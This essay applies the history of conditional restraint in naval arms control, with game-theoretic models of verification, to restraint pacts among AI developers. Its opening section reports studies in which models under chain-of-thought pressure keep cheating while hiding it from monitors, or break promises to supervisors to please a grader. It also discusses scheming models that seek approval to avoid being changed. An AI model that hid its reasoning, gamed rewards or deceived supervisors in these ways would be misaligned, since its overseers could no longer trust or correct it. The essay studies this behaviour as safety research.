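# Conditional moratoria and escalator clauses in arms control, and what they show about restraint among AI developers

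## How conditional restraint works

Conditional restraint means holding back from an activity only while specified others also hold back. Rival states have tried it with warships (1922 to 1936) and with nuclear tests (1958 to 1961, and again since 1985). Biologists tried it with recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1975. Since 2023, several AI developers have made conditional pledges.

Training practices, such as what to reward or penalise, are a hard case for conditional restraint among AI developers. Some practices may make scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers, less likely or easier to catch. But they may also slow the developer down or reduce performance. Rivals cannot easily see who follows such practices, so a developer that adopts one may be the only one accepting these disadvantages and has no simple way to find out.

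One such practice is to keep a model's written reasoning out of what training rewards or penalises. Many current models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this text can be revealing because reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, usually bases the reward on the final answer, and so puts little pressure on the working to look innocent. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to omit it and cheat anyway. Google saw this in a small training run that was not used for any released model, according to a passage of its Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, talk of cheating fell by 61% while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model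 never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that leaving a model's reasoning alone might require a developer to go back to an earlier saved version or pass over a new design whose reasoning nobody can read. They also grant that some ways of supervising the reasoning could make models safer, so a flat ban might sacrifice some safety.

Another practice is to avoid rewards that teach a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty; the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could finish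 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

A model that seeks its grader's approval may want approval for its own sake, or it may be scheming, with other aims that it protects by seeking approval to avoid being changed. The two would look alike in training because both would get top scores, so the training process would have nothing to correct. To avoid this, a developer has to close loopholes in its tests before training on them, which takes time, or do less of this kind of training, which probably means a weaker model.

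### The five parts

Conditional restraint needs a limit on what the parties may do, a trigger event that releases a party from its restraint, and a standard of evidence for deciding whether the trigger has occurred. It also needs a permitted response, which can range from matching the rival's breach to dropping the limit altogether, and a way to return to restraint afterwards.

Suppose several developers agree not to penalise written reasoning. The limit is hard to define because training pressure can reach the reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding answers for looking good may also shape the working that leads up to them. The trigger has to account for accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to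 the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such accident. If the trigger ignored intent, it would have released every rival from the agreement. The parties would also have to agree beforehand what counts as evidence, such as an outside assessor's report, a company's own admission or a leak. In response to a breach, rivals could suspend this one commitment until the offender returns to it, or abandon all their commitments at once. To return to compliance, the offender might have to retrain the model, or only show that it has repaired its process.

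Parties can set the terms of conditional restraint by declaration or by treaty. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, usually declared rather than set by treaty. In a moratorium by parallel declaration, each side announces that it will hold back for as long as the other does. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, call this strategy conditional reciprocity, in which the side making the offer states exactly what its rival must do in return. They contrast it with tit-for-tat, in which one side takes a step and waits to see whether the rival answers. In their review of American and Soviet practice, conditional reciprocity drew a matching response most reliably. In 1986, for instance, the US Congress cut off funding for a year for testing anti-satellite weapons against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union kept up its own halt. Such declarations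 need no ratification, but they create no legal duty, and they can easily leave unstated what evidence would show a breach and how restraint would resume after one.

An escalator clause is a written treaty provision that lets parties exceed a limit, by a set procedure, when a rival's conduct threatens them. The procedure may require a party to wait through a notice period between announcing that it will exceed the limit and doing so. Trade agreements contain a similar device, the escape clause, which lets a government suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, show that using such a clause must carry some penalty. Governments would invoke the clause constantly if there were no penalty, and if the penalty were too severe, they would abandon the whole agreement when domestic pressure became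 intense. Escalator clauses respond to a rival rather than to domestic pressure, but they raise a similar problem. If exceeding the limit is too easy, the limit means little, and if it is too hard, a frightened party will leave the treaty.

### The repeated game

Game theory can be used to estimate roughly how good the evidence must be. In a repeated game, two rivals choose each period whether to hold back. A period might be the time it takes to train one generation of models. Each rival gets R per period if both hold back and P if neither does. A rival that secretly cheats while the other holds back gets T, where T > R > P. Each values a payoff one period away at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, so a more patient rival has a higher δ.

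Evidence of cheating is imperfect. If a party cheats, the agreement ends with probability q per period. If nobody cheats, a false alarm can still end it, with probability f per period. Once the agreement has ended, both sides race and get P in every period from then on.

It helps to count only what each side gains over racing. A party that holds back gains R−P each period for as long as the agreement survives, which is worth (R−P)/(1−δ+δf) in total. A party that keeps cheating gains T−P each period until the agreement ends, which is worth (T−P)/(1−δ+δq). Restraint pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, that is, if

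(R−P)(1−δ+δq) ≥ (T−P)(1−δ+δf).

Cheating once and then behaving gives the same condition. With T=5, R=3 and P=1, detection has to reach these levels:

| Patience (δ) | False alarms per period (f) | Cheat's payoff per period after discovery | Detection needed per period (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.44 |

The detection probability in the top row, 0.11, is surprisingly low. A patient party has so much future cooperation to lose that a one-in-nine chance of being caught each period is enough to deter it.

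With these payoffs, each percentage point of false alarms raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating by two points. False alarms also reduce the agreement's value over racing, from 20 to about 13.8 when f is 0.05. Impatience does more damage. A developer that expects the contest to be settled within a few periods will put little weight on later ones, and at δ=0.6 the chance of detection must be at least two in three to deter cheating. Below δ=0.5, even certain detection is not enough.

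The bottom row matters most for AI training, because a model stays trained after a violation is discovered and the developer may keep part of its lead. In that row the cheat keeps receiving 2.5 per period after discovery, compared with 1 in the other rows, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.44. If the lasting payoff exceeds about 2.8, even certain discovery at the end of the first period no longer deters cheating.

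*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements enforced through AI chips, treats the same issue in terms of a defector's odds of winning. If an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe and neither side values victory too highly, a side would need odds of about 3 to 1 before defection looked rational. Faster detection helps keep the odds below that.

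Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a related one-round game for two countries that pause AI development. A country that cheats undetected gets the full payoff from cheating, while one caught in time ends up in a race. With payoffs of 3.2 for a successful cheat, 2.5 for a joint pause and 1.0 for a race, a 32% chance of timely detection deters cheating. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, Gan's rule would require a 50% chance, far above the 0.11 of the repeated game, because a single round leaves no later cooperation to lose. A rival who cheats without weighing the payoffs would still succeed 68% of the time when the chance of detection is 32%.

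Gan also shows that the standard of monitoring an agreement needs can rise while it runs. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. In the worked example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Stopping a secret programme at that point takes about twice as much monitoring, which is more than either country will accept, and cooperation stops being sustainable at month 18.9. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan models a halt in capability, which is easier to observe than a training practice. Still, a rule about training could also become harder to sustain if faster training shortened the time between a breach and a decisive lead.

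Suppose instead that an alarm suspends the agreement for five periods, after which both sides return to restraint. With δ=0.9 and f=0.05, the agreement is worth about 16.9 more than racing, up from 13.8, because a false alarm no longer ends it permanently. But a side caught cheating can also return to the agreement, so the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.21 to 0.37.

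### What the model leaves out

In the game, an alarm either rings or does not, and both sides hear it, but real evidence comes in degrees, and someone must decide how much is enough to sound the alarm. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a party that does not know whether its partner will comply anyway, violate anyway, or comply only under threat of detection. The right threshold for the alarm depends on how likely each type is, and in some cases the party does best not to verify at all. The accused may also dispute the finding, or may not know what its own engineers did.

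Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state vulnerable to its rival. An AI developer that opened its training records would show competitors how it builds its models, so the harm from raising q might outweigh the gain from restraint.

Each player in the game is also a single decision-maker, with no legislature, shareholders or rival factions. One analyst, writing about AI agreements in War on the Rocks, expects domestic opponents to use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance. Complaints about evidence are also not always sincere. *The politics of verification* reviews four decades of US-Soviet talks and finds it unclear how far worries about compliance reflected a real wish for enforceable agreements.

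Adding players makes restraint harder. If six developers each run a 2.5% risk per period of a false accusation, and any accusation ends the agreement, then f, the chance per period that a false accusation ends it, rises to about 0.14. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and the payoffs in the table, deterring a cheat then requires at least a 0.39 chance that cheating ends the agreement. A non-party, meaning a state or developer that has not joined, makes restraint harder by lowering the value of holding back. With no false accusations, if a non-party's advance cuts R, the payoff from mutual restraint, from 3 to 2 and changes nothing else, the required chance of detection triples from 0.11 to 0.33, even though every member complies.

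The condition also doesn't show how restraint begins. It leaves out the payoff to a party that holds back while its rival races, yet fear of that outcome stops anyone from going first. Both sides racing remains a stable outcome of the game however good the evidence is, because neither gains by stopping alone.

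## Naval limits and their escape clauses, 1922–1936

The main naval powers avoided the problem of who should stop building first by agreeing to stop together. On 6 February 1922, in Washington, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their capital ships. These were battleships and any other warships, except aircraft carriers, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each for the ships that would replace their existing fleets, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start a new one for ten years. The treaty set separate ceilings for aircraft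 carriers and capped the size and guns of cruisers, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a power could build.

No power had the right to inspect another's shipyards. Each had to tell the others when it authorised a new capital ship, laid the keel and finished the ship, and had to give the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. Hiding a battleship altogether would have been difficult, because only a few yards could build one and the hull stood in the open for a long time. The treaty allowed about three years for the work, since a power could lay a new keel 17 years after completing the old ship but could not replace that ship until it was 20 years old.

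A ship's weight was much harder to check. The treaty counted standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water, and an outsider could only estimate it from the hull. A rough estimate in tons is the length, beam and draught in feet multiplied together, then multiplied by about 0.55 to allow for the hull's curves and divided by 35, the number of cubic feet of seawater in a ton. A hull 700 feet long with a beam of 106 feet comes to about 35,000 tons at a draught of 30 feet and about 38,500 tons at 33 feet. An observer watching the slipway would see the same length and beam in both cases but could not see the draught, which shows only when a ship is afloat and loaded.

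### Ways out of the Washington Treaty

Under Article XXI of the Washington Naval Treaty, a power could call a conference if it thought changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security, but it had to keep to its limits unless the others agreed to amend them. Article XXII let a power at war notify the others and suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. The others would then consult, and if they failed to agree, any of them could suspend too. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936 and let any power end it for all five with two years' notice. All five then had to meet within a year of the notice.

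None of these articles was an escalator clause in the strict sense. In peacetime, a power alarmed by a rival's shipbuilding could ask for a meeting or withdraw after a two-year wait, but it could not build a few extra ships and stay in the treaty.

### Article 21 of the London Treaty

The London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but stayed out of Part III, which capped each navy's completed tonnage by category. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives Part III in full. The United States and Britain could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers, and Japan could have 105,500. Each of the three could have 52,700 tons of submarines.

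Britain was exposed because it had agreed to limit its destroyers while France and Italy remained free to build against each other in the Mediterranean. According to the New Zealand Herald editorial *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), written when the clause came into use, the three parties added Article 21 as an afterthought, mainly because they expected the French and Italian rivalry to threaten Britain there.

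A party could invoke the article if, in "the opinion of that Party", new construction by a power outside Part III had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two parties which categories it would enlarge, by how much and why, and could then proceed without anyone's consent. The article set no waiting period and no upper bound on the increase. The other two parties could then make a proportionate increase in the same category or categories, and all three had to consult promptly through diplomatic channels.

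Article 21 dealt only with threats from non-parties. If Japan had secretly exceeded its own quota, the clause would not have released Britain and the United States from their limits, and they would have had to treat the excess as an ordinary breach. The clause also did not require a party to scrap the extra ships once the outside threat had passed. The only drawback to using it was that rivals could match the increase, which is a mild version of the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner think any escape clause needs.

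Even the matching rule was unclear. In 1930, US Navy Secretary Charles Adams thought the United States could respond to a rival's additional light cruisers by adding heavy ones. Admiral William Pratt disagreed, and the two sides never settled the question.

### Japan gives notice

Japan set an end date for the whole system before anyone used Article 21. It objected to the ratio, which fixed its battle fleet at three-fifths of the American or British one. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) records that on 29 December 1934 Washington received Japan's notice ending the 1922 treaty, two days before the deadline for a notice that would end it in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible.

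Tokyo presented this as a claim to equal status. That autumn, according to a telegram in the U.S. State Department papers, the Japanese foreign minister had told an American diplomat that Japan did not intend to build a navy equal to Britain's or America's and hoped for an understanding that would prevent a naval race.

Japan's notice required the five powers to confer within a year, and they met in London in December 1935. Japan asked for a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for each of the largest navies. Britain and the United States refused. Their fleets had several oceans to guard, so equal totals would have given Japan the stronger fleet in its own waters. The summaries in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* show that the French and Italians were also ready to reject the demand. Japan withdrew on 15 January 1936. Its foreign minister had kept the navy from walking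 out sooner, but the American ambassador in Tokyo thought the two disagreed only about tactics.

Japan gave lawful notice of withdrawal because it no longer accepted the terms. No breach, accusation or false alarm played any part, and better evidence of what its rivals were building would not have changed its decision.

### The clause in use, 1936

Part III capped the tonnage each navy could have in service on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. A navy with old ships above its cap therefore had to scrap them to meet a limit that ended the same day.

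Britain had such ships and decided early to keep them. On 3 February 1936, Davis (1936) reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that the British meant to invoke the clause to keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers, meaning those older than the age at which the treaty allowed a replacement. They still planned to scrap their surplus cruisers. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, for 21 May 1936, the treaty allowance would have left Britain with 117 destroyers at the end of the year, and the extra tonnage meant another 37, all more than 12 years old.

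The British first tried to get this by friendly agreement. Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, pointed out that Article 21 required only a notification, and the Admiralty's spokesman replied that the government would still prefer agreement. But Hull wrote in June, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, that it would be preferable for Britain to invoke Article 21, and he reserved the American right to keep a proportionate amount if it did. His preference makes sense, because an informal exception for Britain would have given the other parties no automatic right to one.

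Britain invoked the clause on 15 July. The United States replied that it must "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers as well, according to a New York Times report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Britain had raised its cap by 26.7%, and the same percentage of Japan's smaller cap was about 28,000 tons.

Japan did not have enough old destroyers to use up its share. It announced that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and make up most of the difference with 15,598 tons of submarines, and it offered no legal argument for the switch (Timaru Herald, *Japan's Excess of Submarines*, 1936). The treaty article allowed matching only in the category that the first party had named. The US Navy Secretary, Claude Swanson, told reporters that the plan would violate the treaty (Southland Times, *Japan's Naval Plans*, 1936). Britain had no surplus submarines to keep in response,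 but Bingham reported in September that the Foreign Office did not regard the practical consequences of keeping the old submarines as very alarming (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*).

The United States objected that Japan could not swap tonnage in one category for tonnage in another, but said it could invoke Article 21 in its own right for submarines. On 17 December a Japanese embassy secretary asked the State Department whether it would object if Japan did so. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the reply that the United States would question neither the increase nor Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the increase, so long as Japan used the article. Japan gave formal notice on 28 December for exactly the 15,598 tons it had announced in the summer. Two days later the United States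 said that it would keep a proportionate amount of submarine tonnage.

In the same weeks Britain reversed its plan to scrap its surplus cruisers and gave notice that it would keep five. Papers Past's *Britain to Retain Five Cruisers* reported that it promised to use them only as anti-aircraft ships and for no more than five years of peacetime service. Saito, in another note to the Secretary of State, answered that Japan would keep one old cruiser of 3,120 tons. The United States claimed a proportionate increase, although Evening Star's *British Naval Strength* (1936) noted that it had no over-age cruisers to keep. The United States kept a further 19,000 tons of destroyers under a different article, which allowed a navy to transfer tonnage from light cruisers to destroyers, up to 10% of the destroyer allowance. The 19,000 tons equaled 10% of the allowance after the July increase.

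### Whether the trigger had been met

Britain's destroyers come closest to satisfying the article. In an editorial, the New Zealand Herald counted more than 70 submarines that European powers outside Part III had laid down or planned, and destroyers were the usual defence against submarines. But it also gave two reasons unrelated to foreign shipbuilding. These were the emergency in the Mediterranean and the age of Britain's own fleet, built mostly in 1917–19, with only 27 new destroyers due to replace 117 old ones.

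Britain had also approved some of the foreign construction. In 1935 it agreed that Germany could build up to 35% of British tonnage, and a critic whose speech appears in Hansard's *Admiralty Office* estimated that this would mean at least 16 cruisers, 52,000 tons of destroyers and 30 submarines. Article 21 made no exception for construction that the complaining party had accepted.

The cruisers are a weaker case. In May 1936 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that he had been careful the year before not to claim a right to increase cruiser tonnage (Hansard 1936). By December the government was claiming that right. Samuel Hoare, the minister for the navy, justified it by "the deterioration of the general international situation" (Hansard, 17 December 1936) and did not name any ship that another country was building. Japan's message to Washington likewise cited the needs of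 national defence in the international situation at the time. Both statements may have been true, but Article 21 required new construction by an outside power, so two of the three invocations in 1936 relied on a ground the article did not recognise.

When Churchill asked in May which tribunal would rule on the cruisers, Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, answered that there was none and that the treaty left the matter to the judgment and good faith of the governments concerned. The other parties could have protested, but each gained the right to keep more ships of its own if it stayed quiet.

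The adjustment was orderly in form. Each party announced its increase and gave a reason. Washington insisted on using the proper article, which gave it a right to match Japan's submarines that it would not have had under a simple swap. The increases also involved only old ships. Hoare told Parliament that the cruiser decision might affect what the other two powers scrapped but would certainly not affect what they built.

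In practice, the caps had stopped restraining anyone. The destroyer cap rose by more than a quarter, and Japan's submarine cap by 30%. Britain's measure against submarines in European waters ended with more submarines in the Pacific. The New Zealand Herald doubted that the American and Japanese increases had much to do with Britain, and attributed them to the antagonism between those two countries and to Japan's plans in Asia.

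The clause did not cause the collapse, though. The caps were about to lapse because of Japan's notice, and a party that obeyed them to the end would have destroyed usable ships to comply for a single day. In repeated-game terms, this was the last period, so there was no future cooperation left to protect. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how Article 21 would have worked in a year like 1932, when a party that interpreted the trigger loosely would have risked losing several more years of restraint.

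### The treaty of 1936

After Japan left the London conference, the remaining powers gave up on limiting total tonnage. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed on 25 March 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the number each navy could build. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis called the absence of Japan and Italy and the lack of any limit on totals the treaty's two regrettable omissions. Italy had helped draft the text, but it was under British and French sanctions over its war in Abyssinia and would not sign.

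Article 4 kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14. The lower limit would last only if every signatory of the 1922 treaty agreed to it before the new treaty came into force, and in any case by 1 April 1937. Otherwise the limit would automatically return to 16 inches. Article 21 had left the limit in place until a party acted, but here a government could raise it for everybody by doing nothing. Japan had little reason to help its rivals keep the lower limit.

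Japan refused the 14-inch limit in March 1937, after Britain had already committed itself. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the two battleships of Britain's 1936 programme carried 14-inch guns because of the limit, while the United States, which had been wary of it from the start, went on to adopt 16-inch guns.

The treaty's other escape clauses were more careful than Article 21, as a comparison shows.

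| Clause | Trigger | Wait | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | New construction by a power outside Part III | None | Tonnage caps in the categories named, with proportionate increases for the others |
| 1936, Article 6(2) | Cruiser building by any power, party or not | None, beyond the usual notice for a new ship | The ban on larger cruisers, for every party |
| 1936, Article 25 | A non-party authorises, builds or buys a ship over the limits | Three months | The limits on size and guns, for every party |
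| 1936, Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances | Three months | The party's announced building programme for that year |

Under Article 25, which the parties invoked in 1938, a party had to state exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. All the parties then had to consult, with the aim of keeping the departures as small as possible. Ninety days after the first notice, each party could depart from the limits for the rest of the treaty's term. A battleship took about three years to build, so a party that feared falling behind lost little by waiting.

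Article 25's trigger was also more exact, since it depended on a particular ship breaking a particular limit. But the article did not say how a party would establish the facts about a ship a non-party was building, and non-parties had no duty to report anything.

The main innovation of the 1936 treaty was advance notice. The 1922 treaty had required reports as a new ship progressed, and the 1930 treaty had required them within a month of laying the keel. The 1936 treaty required each party to send the others its yearly building programme and the details of each ship, including its designed speed and horsepower, and barred it from laying the keel until four months after they had received both. An important change to the design restarted the four-month wait. Duff Cooper, the navy minister, told Parliament in July 1937 that advance notice struck at two great dangers in international affairs,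 suspicion and surprise (Hansard 1937). The accompanying British law let the Admiralty enter private British shipyards for information, but the treaty gave no party a right to enter another's shipyards. Cooper admitted that a state might hold back some of its plans, and said treaties were a waste of time unless one assumed nations would behave honourably.

Article 26 of the treaty released a party from its announced programme for the current year but left the limits on size and guns in place. Albert Alexander, replying for the Labour opposition, thought the treaty "mostly paper". He overstated the article's reach when he said it was so wide that nothing would restrain a power determined to do as it liked.

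His stronger complaint was about the missing caps on total tonnage. British naval spending averaged about £55 million a year from 1923 to 1934 and reached £105 million in 1937. Yet by his figures Britain's share of the leading navies' spending was near a third in 1937, as it had been in 1934 and before the First World War, so the extra money bought no relative advantage. The comparison does not prove that the caps had kept spending down, since the 1920s were also a calmer decade, but it shows what the powers lost when they returned to building without a ceiling.

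Article 29 provided that nothing in the treaty would set a precedent for any future one. The signatories expected to negotiate again in 1941 and did not want concessions made in 1936 held against them then. The 1930 treaty had contained a similar reservation about the conference due in 1935, and Japan had used that conference to reopen everything. Anyone who models a later agreement on Article 25 is therefore using a design that its own signatories declined to be bound by again.

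Japan's absence also weakened the exchange of information among the countries that took part. Britain signed separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union on 17 July 1937. The Soviet government asked to be excused from reporting the ships it kept in the Far East, since Japan did not have to report its own, and the other powers thought this fair. Three days later Churchill and others pressed Cooper about Japanese guns. He said he was fairly sure that Japan was making 16-inch guns but had no information about anything larger.

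## Japan's secret battleships and the end of the naval limits, 1937–1939

Seven months before Cooper's answer to Churchill, the British ambassador in Tokyo had told the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, in confidence that Britain believed the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, passed this to Washington and added that naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons. Cooper may have been strictly accurate, since a gun being tested has not yet been adopted for a ship. But these early hints were closer to the truth than the reports governments acted on in 1938.

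### The gun limit lapses

The 14-inch limit needed Japan's consent by 1 April 1937, and Britain spent the winter trying to get it. Its mildest idea was a "semiofficial" assurance, which Bingham described to Washington in December. Japan would state that it had no plans for ships with larger guns and would promise to tell Britain before taking any step towards building them. The assurance would have warned rivals without binding Japan to a treaty it had rejected.

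Japan gave no such assurance, and in January Britain became blunter. Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that the British ambassador would tell Tokyo that every other major naval power had accepted the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan had to decide whether to be the only one to refuse. It answered that it opposed any limit on the quality of ships without a limit on their number, according to Hull's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937). Japan formally declined on 27 March, as Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937).

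The ceiling returned to 16 inches, but the United States did not use the higher limit at once. On 4 June Hull asked the other signatories of the 1922 treaty to keep to 14 inches. He warned that the president would soon have to choose the guns for two battleships that American yards had already begun. Britain, France and Italy reportedly answered favourably, but Japan would agree only as part of a complete settlement (Papers Past's *U.S. Again Tries For 14-Inch Gun Limit*). Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) attributed the refusal to the Japanese navy's desire for "the advantages of liberty and secrecy".

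In July the United States announced 16-inch guns for both ships. A British MP asked whether Japan or America had been the one to adopt the larger gun (Hansard (1937)). The question was fair, because Japan had not announced a gun size and had only declined to promise to observe a limit. Britain could not find out by asking Japan, because the British and Japanese navies had stopped exchanging information when the older treaties expired (Hansard (1937)).

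Britain was worse off for having committed itself first. *Japan's Refusal to Limit Guns* (Southland Times, 1937) reported that Britain would keep its 14-inch guns whatever Japan decided. By 1941 Churchill, then prime minister, thought the ships "gravely undergunned" (Weapons and Warfare, a military history site). The Americans had started building their hulls before settling on the guns, so they could wait for Japan's answer and still change their plans.

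### Three notes and a refusal

By early 1938, American officials believed that Japan was building or planning one or two battleships of 43,000 tons, "largely for show purposes", and an unknown number of heavily armed cruisers, which worried American naval experts more (Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*). Time magazine put the battleships at 46,000 tons.

On 5 February Britain, France and the United States each sent Tokyo a note asking for explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded, and warning that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action (Hansard (1938)). Britain wrote that without such assurances the reports "must be deemed to be authentic" (ibiblio). The three governments had therefore told Japan in advance that they would treat silence as confirmation.

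Japan refused a week later. It complained that the powers were treating it as the violator of a treaty it had never signed, and argued that withholding information did not prove it was building oversized ships. It offered talks if the powers put total tonnage first. A statement issued with the reply added that Japan's armaments were small compared with Britain's and America's, and that it could not risk disclosing its plans (Papers Past's *Details Refused*).

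Japan's refusal was weaker evidence that it was building beyond the limit than the notes implied. Suppose that, after hearing the rumours, a rival thought there was an even chance that Japan was exceeding the limit, and that Japan would refuse to answer 95% of the time if it was. If Japan would have refused only 10% of the time when it was complying, a refusal raises the probability that it was exceeding the limit to about 90%. If it would have refused 60% of the time when complying, the probability rises only to about 61%. These numbers are invented, but Japan's record suggests the higher rate, because Japan had two reasons to refuse whether or not it was complying. Its navy minister had declared in December 1936 that the navy would keep its construction secret, and one of its naval officials said in February 1938 that giving the assurance would be a step back towards the hated ratios.

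The one attempt to resolve the impasse came when the Japanese ambassador in London called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* gives the British answer. Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not at present intend to build any ship outside the limits while the treaty lasted. It would also have to give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres and warn the other powers before departing from them. The British saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return, and the figures could stay unpublished as long as Parliament was told they were satisfactory.

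These terms asked only for Japan's word, not for inspection. They met its public objection to one-sided disclosure, though not its demand for equal fleets. The British had little hope, and thought it best to give notice at once and use the three-month wait for any further talks. In June, the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Race* (1938) reported that Britain had spent six weeks seeking a gesture from Tokyo without receiving one.

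### Evidence for Article 25

The treaty gave the three powers two exits. Article 25 covered a non-party's oversized ship, and Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances. American officials disagreed about which article to use and whether to act alone. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that the US Navy wanted to act alone under Article 25 and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Norman Davis, who had negotiated the treaty, wanted to act with Britain, and only on the ships America would actually build. He preferred Article 26 because he thought the United States could not certify that Japan had built or authorised anything.

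Article 25 required more evidence than Article 26 but gave more freedom, because Article 26 left the limits on ship size and guns in place. A navy that wanted larger ships therefore had a reason to claim the evidence was good enough to invoke Article 25.

Hull at first agreed with Davis about the evidence. In a telegram of 8 March that Roosevelt approved, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limits. He argued instead that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. This argument was more candid because it did not depend on guessing what Japan was building. But by the same reasoning, secrecy by any non-party would release every member from the limits, even if the non-party had built no oversized ships.

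Later that month Hull gave way. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he still thought Article 26 legally safer but would accept Article 25 if the other parties preferred it. He proposed stating in the notice that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain likewise stated in its notice that, since Japan would not give assurances, it had to regard the reports "as being substantially correct" (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*). The parties could therefore invoke a clause about ships on the basis of reports that Japan would not deny.

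France would not join Britain and the United States in departing from the limits. At the meeting on 1 March, its representative, Roger Cambon, read a statement that his government had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. He also described the grave consequences for France if the treaty fell and it had to build such ships itself. When Britain and the United States gave notice on 31 March, Paul-Boncour replied in *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador* that France would keep to the limits as long as no continental European power departed from them. France had reason to be strict about evidence from the Pacific because the rivals it feared were Germany and Italy.

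Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships if its rivals built above 35,000 tons. Japan had already begun building such ships, laying down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and her sister *Musashi* on 29 March 1938, two days before the notices. The condition for invoking Article 25 had therefore been met, although the governments that invoked it could not prove this.

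### The argument over a new ceiling

Britain and the United States disagreed about how far to depart from the old limits. According to a summary of an American cable in The Black Vault, a document archive, the British wanted a limit of about 42,000 tons, enough for a balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns. Hull told his ambassador in March to make clear that America had no intention "whatsoever" of fixing an upper limit at any time during the treaty.

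*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that on 12 April the British and French argued for a limit on battleship size. Lord Chatfield, the professional head of the Royal Navy, considered the principle of limiting size to be of the utmost importance, and the British argued that even a high ceiling was better than none. Their agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union also obliged them to announce a definite programme, which they could not do until they knew how far the Americans meant to go. The French feared that without a ceiling the continental navies would build larger battleships and then larger ships of other kinds.

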